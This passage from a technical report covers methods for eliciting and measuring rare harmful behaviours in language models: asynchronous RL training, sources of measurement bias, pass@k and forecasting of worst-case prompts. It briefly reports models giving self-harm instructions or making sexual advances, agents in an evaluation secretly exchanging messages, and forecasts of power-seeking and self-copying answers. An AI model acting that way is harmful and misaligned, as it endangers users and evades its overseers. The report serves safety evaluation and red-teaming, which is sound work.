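Fu and colleagues report that asynchronous training with AReaL was up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 machines took 14.8 hours to train, compared with 41.0 hours using a synchronous version of AReaL. But with verl, an established synchronous system, the same training would have taken an estimated 33.6 hours, which makes AReaL about 2.3 times as fast. For a 32-billion-parameter model on 48 machines, AReaL was only about 1.5 times as fast as verl, taking 31.1 hours instead of 46.4. Where Fu and colleagues compared scores, the asynchronous models did about as well as the synchronous ones.

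Senghaas and colleagues work at Prime Intellect, which has published its training system, prime-rl. They used it to train INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, on 480 H200 GPUs. Of these, 352 generated text and 128 did the training. Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts, with up to 65,536 tokens of context. A step took about 1,500 seconds when the servers loaded new weights during rollouts, and more than twice as long when they didn't.

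Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for its programming tasks. The standard method sends commands through Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers. All the requests passed through one central service, and each command could take 2.5 seconds to start, so the company built a direct connection to the sandboxes. With the usual way of spreading inference over many machines, adding machines soon stopped increasing the speed. When the company ran each machine as an independent server, throughput grew in proportion to the number of machines.

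Hu and colleagues compared several methods on 128 H800 GPUs, using a 32-billion-parameter model. DORA, which finishes long rollouts under the old weights, processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. It was only 1.11 times as fast as a system that pauses rollouts and continues them with new weights, so most of the gain came from not waiting for long rollouts to finish. Over 100 updates, the training reward stayed close to that of the synchronous run, although it rose somewhat more slowly when DORA kept more old versions of the weights in use.

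In production, with 4,096 accelerators and a model of about 500 billion parameters, DORA generated rollouts 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agentic tasks. Whole training runs were two to four times as fast. All these comparisons used Meituan's own software, and Hu and colleagues say they have not yet tested DORA directly against verl or AReaL.

These gains depend on rollouts being long and varying widely in length, and Fu and colleagues found that the advantage can be smaller with shorter contexts. An investigator that writes short prompts and receives short replies may therefore gain little from asynchronous training. A synchronous system is also easier to check, because every rollout in a batch comes from the same policy. Microsoft AI still trains without stale data in smaller experiments and for debugging. For reasoning models and agents, the time saved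 usually justifies the extra complexity.

### Time-outs and failed rollouts

A slow model can look less capable than it is when a test has a time limit. 3Blue1Brown describes a case in which GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Transluce traced the difference to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's attempts and 29% of the older one's. The instructions had not mentioned a time limit. Microsoft AI ignored the preset limits when it tested its own model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so that server speed would not affect the score.

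In a search for harmful behaviour, time-outs can make a model look safer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts time out and 80 of the other 800 show the behaviour. If the software returns an empty response for each time-out and the judge counts it as a refusal, the measured rate is 8%. The rate among completed rollouts is 10%. If all 200 timed-out rollouts would have shown the behaviour, the rate would be 28%. A report should therefore give the number of time-outs as well as the rate.

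Leaving out failed rollouts can hide the behaviour too. Senghaas and colleagues exclude a rollout from training when its sandbox fails. This is sensible if sandboxes fail at random, but a model's own commands can crash a sandbox, and then the rule removes rollouts that a safety researcher might want to see. Someone should read a sample of the failed rollouts before deciding how to count them.

Retries can cause a similar bias. Suppose 10% of rollouts show the behaviour, half of these crash because they are unusually long, and no other rollouts crash. If the system restarts each failed rollout from the beginning until one finishes, only about 5.3% of the finished rollouts will show the behaviour. The final data will have the right number of rollouts and no sign of a problem.

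### Missing long rollouts and mixed versions

Abandoning long rollouts changes the measured rate of a behaviour whenever that rate varies with rollout length. Suppose 900 of 1,000 rollouts are short, with a 1% rate of the behaviour, and 100 are long, with a 20% rate. The overall rate is 2.9%, but a system that drops all the long rollouts will measure 1%. Hu and colleagues warn that dropping them also distorts the advantages in GRPO. If the only success in a group is a long rollout, removing it leaves a group of failures that contributes nothing to the update.

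A limit on staleness can have the same effect, because the policy has more time to change during a long rollout. One test in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a system in which staleness is correlated with response length. How much data a limit removes depends on how long each training step takes. Senghaas and colleagues discarded rollouts generated by more than eight versions of the policy. At 50 tokens a second, a response of 65,536 tokens would take about 1,300 seconds, less than one of their training steps, so the rule would rarely remove it. A rollout in which an agent takes up to 200 turns and waits for tools could last much longer.

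Short rollouts finish first in an asynchronous run, so the early results come mostly from them, even when the system keeps every rollout. The rollouts still unfinished at the end are mostly long, and the researcher should let them finish before calculating a rate.

If the weights change in the middle of a rollout, so that version 10 of the policy begins a response and version 12 completes it, the response is not a sample from either version. The trainer can correct for this approximately, but the response should not count towards either version's measured rate. To measure a rate, the researcher should save one version, keep its weights fixed and generate a separate set of responses.

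### Different probabilities from the same weights

The inference servers and the trainer usually run different software. Even with identical weights, small differences in arithmetic can give the same token different probabilities. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, separate this mismatch from real changes in the policy:

current trainer probability / old server probability = (old trainer probability / old server probability) × (current trainer probability / old trainer probability)

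Suppose the server gave a token a probability of 0.10, but the trainer would have computed 0.08 with the same weights. Later updates raise the trainer's value to 0.12. The overall ratio is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2, which is just within a clipping limit of 0.2. But this ratio is the product of a software mismatch of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8 and a policy change of 0.12/0.08 = 1.5, and the policy change alone exceeds the limit.

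To separate the two, the trainer needs the probability it would have computed under the old weights. Guan and colleagues point out that asynchronous systems often lose this value, because the trainer has already replaced those weights when the rollout arrives. The system can save old versions of the weights, which takes memory, or run a separate model to compute the old probabilities, which takes more hardware. It can also interrupt the rollouts before each update and compute the probabilities then, which takes time.

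According to Senghaas and colleagues, the mismatch can make a run crash after several days if the training method does not correct for it. Microsoft AI reduced the mismatch by using the same 16-bit number format in both systems. A researcher who doesn't check for this problem might mistake an unstable run for evidence that training cannot elicit the behaviour.

The mismatch can also affect estimates of very small probabilities, such as those in the propensity bound. If the software overstates every token's log probability by 0.001, it overstates the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of about 2.7. Scoring the same few hundred responses with both systems would show whether such an error exists.

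### Shared state between sandboxes

Estimates of how often a behaviour occurs usually depend on rollouts being independent, so each rollout should start with a new copy of the same environment. If an agent leaves a file where a later agent can read it, the first rollout can affect the second. Shared accounts, caches and network services can have the same effect. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages although they were meant to be separate.

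Prime Intellect can restrict each sandbox's network access, and it runs the sandboxes under gVisor, software that sits between the model's code and the host machine's operating system. But the sandboxes still share processors. The company aims to put 256 sandboxes on each machine, since most are idle at any given time. If many become busy at once, they can all slow down, and time-outs may then occur in clusters.

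Dependence makes a large sample worth less. If rollouts come in clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between two rollouts in the same cluster, the effective number of rollouts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 rollouts run in clusters of 50 and the correlation within each cluster is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 170 independent rollouts. Calculating the uncertainty from all 1,000 would make the result look much more precise than it is. As a check, the researcher can repeat some of the rollouts one at a time in new sandboxes and see whether the rate changes.

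### What to log

The log should include every rollout the system starts, including those it later cancels or filters out.

| Record | What it allows the researcher to do |
|---|---|
| Prompt, group and sampling settings | Repeat the rollout under the same conditions |
| Policy version for each token, with start and finish times | Calculate staleness and find responses that mix versions |
| Token probabilities from both the server and the trainer | Separate software mismatch from changes in the policy |
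| Reason for ending, such as a final answer, length limit, time-out or crash | Distinguish refusals from system faults |
| Each retry and the partial response before it | Check whether failed rollouts differ from finished ones |
| Sandbox identity, starting image, tool calls and network connections | Look for contact or shared files between rollouts |
| Version of the tested model, judge and rubric, with the full verdict | Score the responses again after a correction |
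| Whether the system filtered the rollout or trained on it | Calculate the rate from all attempts |

Most of this takes little storage. A token's identity and its two probabilities fit into 12 bytes, so the example batch of 82 million tokens needs about one gigabyte. A thousand such batches would need about a terabyte, which costs far less than generating the rollouts again.

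## How the number of rollouts changes what is found

Running more rollouts makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear at least once. If each rollout shows the behaviour with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour has probability p = 0.001 per rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% with a thousand rollouts, 86% with two thousand and 95% with three thousand. A 95% chance takes about 3/p rollouts, so a behaviour ten times as rare needs ten times as many. If rollouts share files or slow down together, n is the smaller effective number of rollouts described earlier.

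In training, the number of rollouts also affects what the policy learns, and no formula this simple describes that effect.

### Pass@k

Researchers who test models on mathematics and programming use the same formula under the name *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, apply it to harmful behaviour as well, where a "success" is a response that the developer wants to prevent. If s of b rollouts show the behaviour, the standard estimate is

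pass@k ≈ 1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from b. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 rollouts, the estimate of pass@10 is 19.1%. Putting the observed rate of 2% into the first formula would give 18.3%, and estimates made that way are too low on average. The standard estimate works only if k is no larger than b.

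The pass@k for a set of prompts is the average of each prompt's pass@k, so it depends on how the behaviour is spread among them. Suppose one model shows a behaviour with probability 0.001 on each of 100 prompts, and another shows it with probability 0.1 on a single prompt and never on the other 99. Both have an average rate of 0.001. After 100 attempts at each prompt, pass@100 is 9.5% for the first model and only 1% for the second.

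On a single prompt with p = 0.001, every 693 extra attempts halve the chance of having missed the behaviour. Progress over a whole set of prompts is much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that prompts with a high p succeed early, which leaves mostly prompts with a very low p. If p varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, whose first parameter, α, controls how many prompts have a p close to zero, then for large k the share of prompts without a success after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). If α is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts.

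Researchers can use this regularity to predict pass@k for more attempts than they can run. They usually fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues criticise this method because the points all come from the same samples and differ in reliability, and because the power law may hold only for values of k beyond those tested. They instead fit a beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each prompt. Using an average of 1 to 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 and checked the predictions against 10,000 real attempts per prompt. Their method did at least as well as the older ones in every comparison.

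They also send each new attempt to the prompt that currently looks hardest, choosing the least-tested one if several are tied. A simplified calculation in the paper supports this. In it, the best number of attempts at a prompt with success rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest when p = 1/(2k). To predict pass@1,000, most attempts should therefore go to prompts with a success rate of around 1 in 2,000, and attempts at a prompt that succeeds a quarter of the time would be almost useless. This strategy clearly helped on artificial data with one very hard prompt among many easy ones, but the researchers had difficulty isolating its benefit on real data.

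The importance sampling described earlier can replace most of the ordinary sampling for a single prompt with a very low p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an unsafe version of the tested model, created by activation steering, and reports estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internal activations. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of containing a success, and estimating such a rate to within about 10% would take around a million samples.

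### Many prompts or many samples of each

A researcher with a budget of 10,000 rollouts could try 10,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts 100 times each. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred brings out the behaviour, with probability p = 0.1 per rollout, and the others never do. Trying 10,000 prompts once each would miss the behaviour about 0.005% of the time, compared with 37% for trying 100 prompts 100 times each, because the smaller set may include none that work.

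Spreading a fixed number of rollouts over more prompts never makes a miss more likely, provided that new prompts take no extra effort to obtain and come from the same source. If p is the chance that one rollout on a given prompt shows the behaviour, the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over prompts is at least the nth power of the average of 1 − p. Repeated attempts at the same prompts therefore miss at least as often as single attempts at new ones. If every prompt has the same p, the two plans are equally good.

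However, one response is weak evidence of how often a prompt works. The 10,000 single attempts would produce about ten hits, and each could come from a prompt that works 10% of the time, a prompt that works once in 10,000 attempts or a mistake by the judge. Sampling another hundred responses to each of the ten prompts would usually settle this with only 1,000 more rollouts. A sensible search therefore tries many prompts first and then samples the promising ones many times. Sampling every prompt many times from the start makes sense when prompts take a lot of work to produce, as with a hand-built environment for an agent, or when the researcher needs to know p for every prompt.

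### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

Knowing p for each prompt can show how close a model came to a behaviour that never appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict the results of far larger tests. Evaluations typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, they write, while models in public use process billions a day. They forecast three quantities for n future prompts:

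- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each prompt once

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

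The forecast begins by giving every tested prompt a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the top end of a distribution usually takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the form known as the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

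They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Setting S to 1/n gives the highest score they expect among n prompts. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability p is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied −log₁₀ p by two-thirds, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, −log₁₀ p falls to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for p is about 0.002 for 10,000 prompts and 0.017 for 100,000. This example uses only two points for simplicity. If the highest probability among the 1,000 prompts had instead been about 3 × 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.003, nearly six times lower. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a few top prompts, which differ by chance from one test set to another.

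For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, trying to obtain information about making or using them. The researchers removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. They then used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for much larger sets. In most of these tests they computed the probability of one specific sentence or key word, which takes much less computation than sampling responses. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The simpler method assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

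| Forecast | Gumbel method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, yet Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The other 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method is usually fairly accurate but sometimes fails badly, and developers who make a single forecast can't tell which kind they have. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Raising the number of tested prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 powers of ten. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within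 a factor of ten.

A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled real responses, usually 100 per prompt, and checked whether they contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. The forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts and covered only substances for which no prompt in a first test had worked more than half the time. That accuracy is also easier to achieve when the probabilities are large enough to measure by sampling.

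Another test used about 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, followed by multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt by the model to copy itself elsewhere. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18, on questions where no tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, which are the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers also warn that a model's choice between two written answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended use.

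Forecasts can also help researchers decide how to spend a search budget. Jones and colleagues compared many prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku with fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 combinations of budget and price, forecasts were right about which model would find the stronger prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the 79% figure.

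All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This assumption fails when people adapt their prompts to the model's replies or use the model in new ways. The method also can't predict a behaviour with a separate cause that the test prompts didn't trigger. For example, extrapolating from the scores of prompts without the hidden trigger would miss that the trigger makes one model organism reply in French. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three powers of ten, while a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six.

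### WeirdChat

WeirdChat, the catalogue that the lifeboat example came from, shows what a large search can find in recent models. Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce searched DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra and two Qwen3.6 models. They looked for five kinds of behaviour: harm to the user, inappropriate or illicit behaviour, false accounts of what the model had done, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. The catalogue, released in July 2026, contains more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 annotated transcripts.

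After the two searches, one with access to the model's internals and one without, the researchers grouped similar successful prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Estimates based on the original successes would be too high, because a search keeps the prompts that happened to succeed.

Some of the prompts are ordinary. A user who had spent three hours scrubbing a kitchen floor asked Inkling for a good grout cleaner, and Inkling recommended one, then made a sexual advance. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-harm to a user who wanted a ritual to seal a promise with a friend. Like the lifeboat case, these examples are a good reason to test prompts in bulk.

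This is evidence for large-scale search but not for reinforcement learning in particular, because Chowdhury and colleagues do not describe either search as reinforcement learning. The efficiency of the searches is also hard to judge from the number of patterns without knowing how many prompts they tried.

Prompts in the catalogue work from about 1% to nearly 100% of the time, but this mix of rates probably differs from the mix among prompts in general. If a bulk search takes one response per prompt, a prompt that works every time is 100 times as likely to enter the catalogue as one that works 1% of the time. Prompts with low rates may therefore be much more common than their share of the catalogue suggests.

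### Larger groups in training

In training, a rare behaviour has to appear in a group of rollouts before the policy can learn from that group. If each rollout has a 0.001 probability of showing the behaviour, a group of 16 contains it 1.6% of the time and a group of 512 about 40% of the time. The larger group requires 32 times as many rollouts.

The difference is smaller when the total number of rollouts is fixed. For example, 51,200 rollouts can be split into 3,200 groups of 16 or 100 groups of 512, and about 51 rollouts succeed either way. With the smaller groups, these successes fall in about 51 different groups, so the policy learns from about 800 rollouts. With the larger groups, they fall in about 40 groups, so the policy learns from about 20,500. Nearly all of the additional rollouts are failures. One success among 15 failures already produces a learning signal, so the smaller groups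 don't waste successes that larger groups would use.

The group size changes how strongly each success counts. In GRPO, a lone success has an advantage of about 3.9 in a group of 16 and about 22.6 in a group of 512. If the update averages over the same total number of rollouts, the success in the larger group has nearly six times as much influence. Larger groups also give a more accurate estimate of the expected reward. Smaller groups allow more updates, and an early success can make the next one more likely. When the policy is an investigator, another option is a graded reward such as the propensity bound, which can distinguish between prompts that all fail.

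Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured this trade-off on mathematics problems. They describe the total number of rollouts as

C = B × n × M

where B is the number of problems per update, n the group size and M the number of updates. They trained three models with four to eight billion parameters, using about 120,000 hours of H200 GPU time. On the easy problems, the starting model answered correctly 30–60% of the time. On the hard ones, it succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

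The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. Small groups improved quickly but stopped early, while larger groups kept improving for longer. With 32 problems per update, groups of up to 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. On hard problems, the best size levelled off sooner. The limit on total batch size capped groups at 512 in the hard runs with 32 problems per update, so those runs could not show whether larger groups would eventually help.

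Larger groups made the model more reliable at what it could already do on easy problems, and helped it find rare correct solutions on hard ones, so that it solved more of them at least once. The result on hard problems is more relevant to latent behaviours, although a solution that appears once in 16 attempts is still much more common than a behaviour with p = 0.001.

Penalties that keep a policy varied and close to its starting point helped on easy problems but made training unstable on hard ones, so Cheng and colleagues removed them for hard problems. They also increased the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, because a constant rate made learning too slow with large batches, and a directly proportional one made training unstable. Anyone comparing group sizes has to adjust these settings too, or the effect of a poor learning rate may be mistaken for an effect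 of group size.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides evidence for using smaller groups. It compared 5 and 64 rollouts per prompt on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model learned more from each prompt with 64 rollouts, but early in training it learned more from the same amount of computation with 5. Both group sizes reached a similar peak in pass@k. The computational advantage of small groups was especially clear on the hard problems, where large groups might be expected to help most.

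The two papers agree that small groups suit short runs. For hard problems with a large budget, Cheng and colleagues give better evidence because they varied all three quantities over a wide range. A practical approach is to start with small groups on many prompts and increase the group size when progress slows.

The group size can vary between prompts. Training usually gives each of M prompts N rollouts in each of K passes, for a total of K × M × N. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) keeps that total but gives more rollouts to prompts with a higher estimated value for learning, and lets the allocation change between passes. In a search for rare behaviours, this could move rollouts away from prompts that always succeed. The value of a prompt that has never succeeded is harder to estimate, because a low p and a p of zero can both produce no successes in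 the early rollouts.

### Sixteen or 512 rollouts per prompt

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger groups on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. The model had already completed 3,000 reinforcement learning updates with a method called ProRL, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The researchers continued training on 64 H100 GPUs, either with the same method or with 512 rollouts per prompt, an approach they call BroRL. Reasoning Gym, in the last column, is a collection of reasoning tasks.

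| Training | Rollouts per prompt | Hours | Rollouts generated | Maths | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL | 16 | 56.3 | 4.4 million | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL | 16 | 133.8 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 512 | 98.1 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| BroRL | 512 | 122.8 | 14.1 million | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
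| BroRL | 512 | 173.8 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

BroRL scored higher on all three sets of tasks after 98 hours than ProRL did after 134. The gains were small, at 0.6 points in mathematics and code and about 1.3 in Reasoning Gym. The average difference in success rate across more than 10,000 problems was 0.33 percentage points. According to a statistical test, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test accounts only for variation between problems, so another pair of training runs might give a different result.

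Part of the gain came from faster generation, as the servers produced 72.4 rollouts a second with the larger groups and 36.5 with the smaller ones. The servers can process a prompt once for many responses, and larger batches use the processors more efficiently. An investigator would probably gain less, because the tested model has to process a different prompt in each rollout.

The system also discarded groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. It kept 62% of rollouts with the larger groups and 41% with the smaller ones. A difficult prompt's group is kept if it contains even one success, and hundreds of failures can be kept with it, so the larger groups did not necessarily produce 50% more useful successes.

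Liu and colleagues explain the improvement partly by what happens to answers that the group does not contain. Probabilities have to sum to one, so rewarding some answers can lower the probability of others, including correct ones. In their analysis of a single update to a single token, the expected contribution of unsampled tokens with probability p is proportional to

p²(1 − p)ᴺ

where N is the group size. For p = 0.01, raising N from 16 to 512 reduces this by more than 99%. For p = 0.001, the reduction is only 39%. In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, small groups lowered the probability of some correct tokens, and very large groups avoided this. The same effect could matter for a latent behaviour that takes several forms, since training with small groups might reinforce the first form it finds and make the others rarer.

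The experiment can't show that group size alone caused the improvement. BroRL used 512 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, instead of 16 for each of 512, so each update used eight times as many retained rollouts, and the researchers raised the learning rate to match. To isolate the effect of group size, they would also have needed a run with the larger batch and 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 prompts. They also didn't test group sizes such as 64 or 256, which might give most of the gain. On a few tasks, neither method improved consistently, which the researchers suggest may mean that 512 rollouts were still too few for the harder problems.

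These were also reasoning tasks, where the reward came from checking the answer. Large groups would probably help less when only a fallible judge can recognise the target behaviour, because they also give the judge more chances to reward a mistake.

### What more rollouts don't fix

Extra rollouts add little if they repeat the same strategy. If an investigator asks the tested model to repeat a text in 99% of its prompts, only about 100 of 10,000 rollouts use any other strategy. Penalising earlier strategies, as Li and colleagues did, would help this investigator more than running ten times as many rollouts.

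A weak judge becomes a bigger problem as the number of rollouts grows. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of responses, there is a 63% chance of at least one flag in a thousand rollouts even when the behaviour never occurs. With enough rollouts, the measured pass@k approaches 100% for any model.

A search also can't find behaviour outside its format. WeirdChat covers responses to a single user message, so it can't contain a behaviour that begins only after a long conversation. In the *BLOOM-WILT* tests, longer conversations gave a better trade-off between showing the behaviour and keeping the responses probable than more attempts did, which suggests that the format can matter more than the number of attempts. But an auditor model generated the scenarios, so the tests couldn't cover situations that it didn't generate.

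A better search method may also improve results more than adding rollouts, but there is little evidence from comparisons that use equal computation. *BLOOM-WILT* makes one such comparison, for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B. Keeping the best of several attempts scored 51.0%, while two methods that searched for wording to add to the auditor's message scored only 31.7% and 33.5% with the same computation. As described earlier, letting the auditor revise its strategy did better than repeated attempts, so adapting to the tested model can help, depending on what the method adapts.

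No published study appears to have used the same behaviours and equal computation to compare a trained investigator, an untrained search and training the tested model itself.

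## Telling an existing behaviour from one that training created

Enough training can make a language model do almost anything. If a researcher rewards a model for insulting users until half its responses contain an insult, the result shows that the training worked, but not whether the original model had any tendency to insult people, which may be what the researcher wanted to know.

Whether a behaviour existed before training has no strict yes-or-no answer, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution to a mathematics problem, given an astronomical number of attempts. In practice, researchers have to find out how often the original model showed the behaviour and how much training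 it took to make it common.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers have argued about this mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. As k grows, the original model should catch up if training only made existing solutions more frequent, but stay behind if training taught the model to solve new problems.

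"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared models before and after reinforcement learning. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks, and other models on programming and visual reasoning. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the originals overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts.

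The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
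| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The single-attempt score on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell slightly. After update 150, the single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on new ones, which means much of the later improvement was specific to the training set.

Lists of the solved problems show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. For programming, Yue and colleagues list results for 51 consecutive problems. The trained model solved 20, including one that the original didn't.

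Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, leaving out an ambiguous case, for five of six on AIME. This suggests that guessing explains few of these successes, although the AIME sample is small.

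Their other check used *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a response of T tokens it is

exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the original model, which suggests that the original could easily have written them. This evidence is weaker because it comes from only two problems, and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide an unlikely but decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a token with a one-in-a-million probability raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token the model was certain of.

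Results from distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, support the use of pass@k. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored well above the original at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

However, these results only cover training of a particular length. Yue and colleagues' own run had 450 updates, with eight rollouts per problem. Using 32 rollouts raised pass@k slightly, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the original. ProRL, whose 3,000-update run BroRL continued, argues that prolonged training does achieve this and finds solutions the original model doesn't. Both findings could be true, because they concern very different amounts of training.

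Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new ability even when its pass@k falls. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, is already almost exactly 100%, and further training cannot raise it. But training can still concentrate the model on a few solutions, so that it stops solving some other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score for one attempt on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while the score for 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

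During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems, so the total it could solve fell.

Part of this movement must be noise, which Chen and colleagues analyse separately. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. If a researcher then drew another 256 attempts from the same untrained model, it would solve the problem at least once about 40% of the time and appear to have learned something. A second set drawn before training is therefore a useful control for any claim that training made a problem solvable.

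Chen and colleagues also tried training only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would provide no training signal from such a group, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed reward of −1, which makes that answer less likely and leaves more probability for others. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the original model's level. Because the training never rewarded a correct solution, it is hard to say that it taught the model new ones. It may have made solutions the model could already produce more likely by reducing the probability of more common mistakes.

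Their full method, BBG, gives more weight to problems with few or no successes. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Original model | Standard reinforcement learning | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

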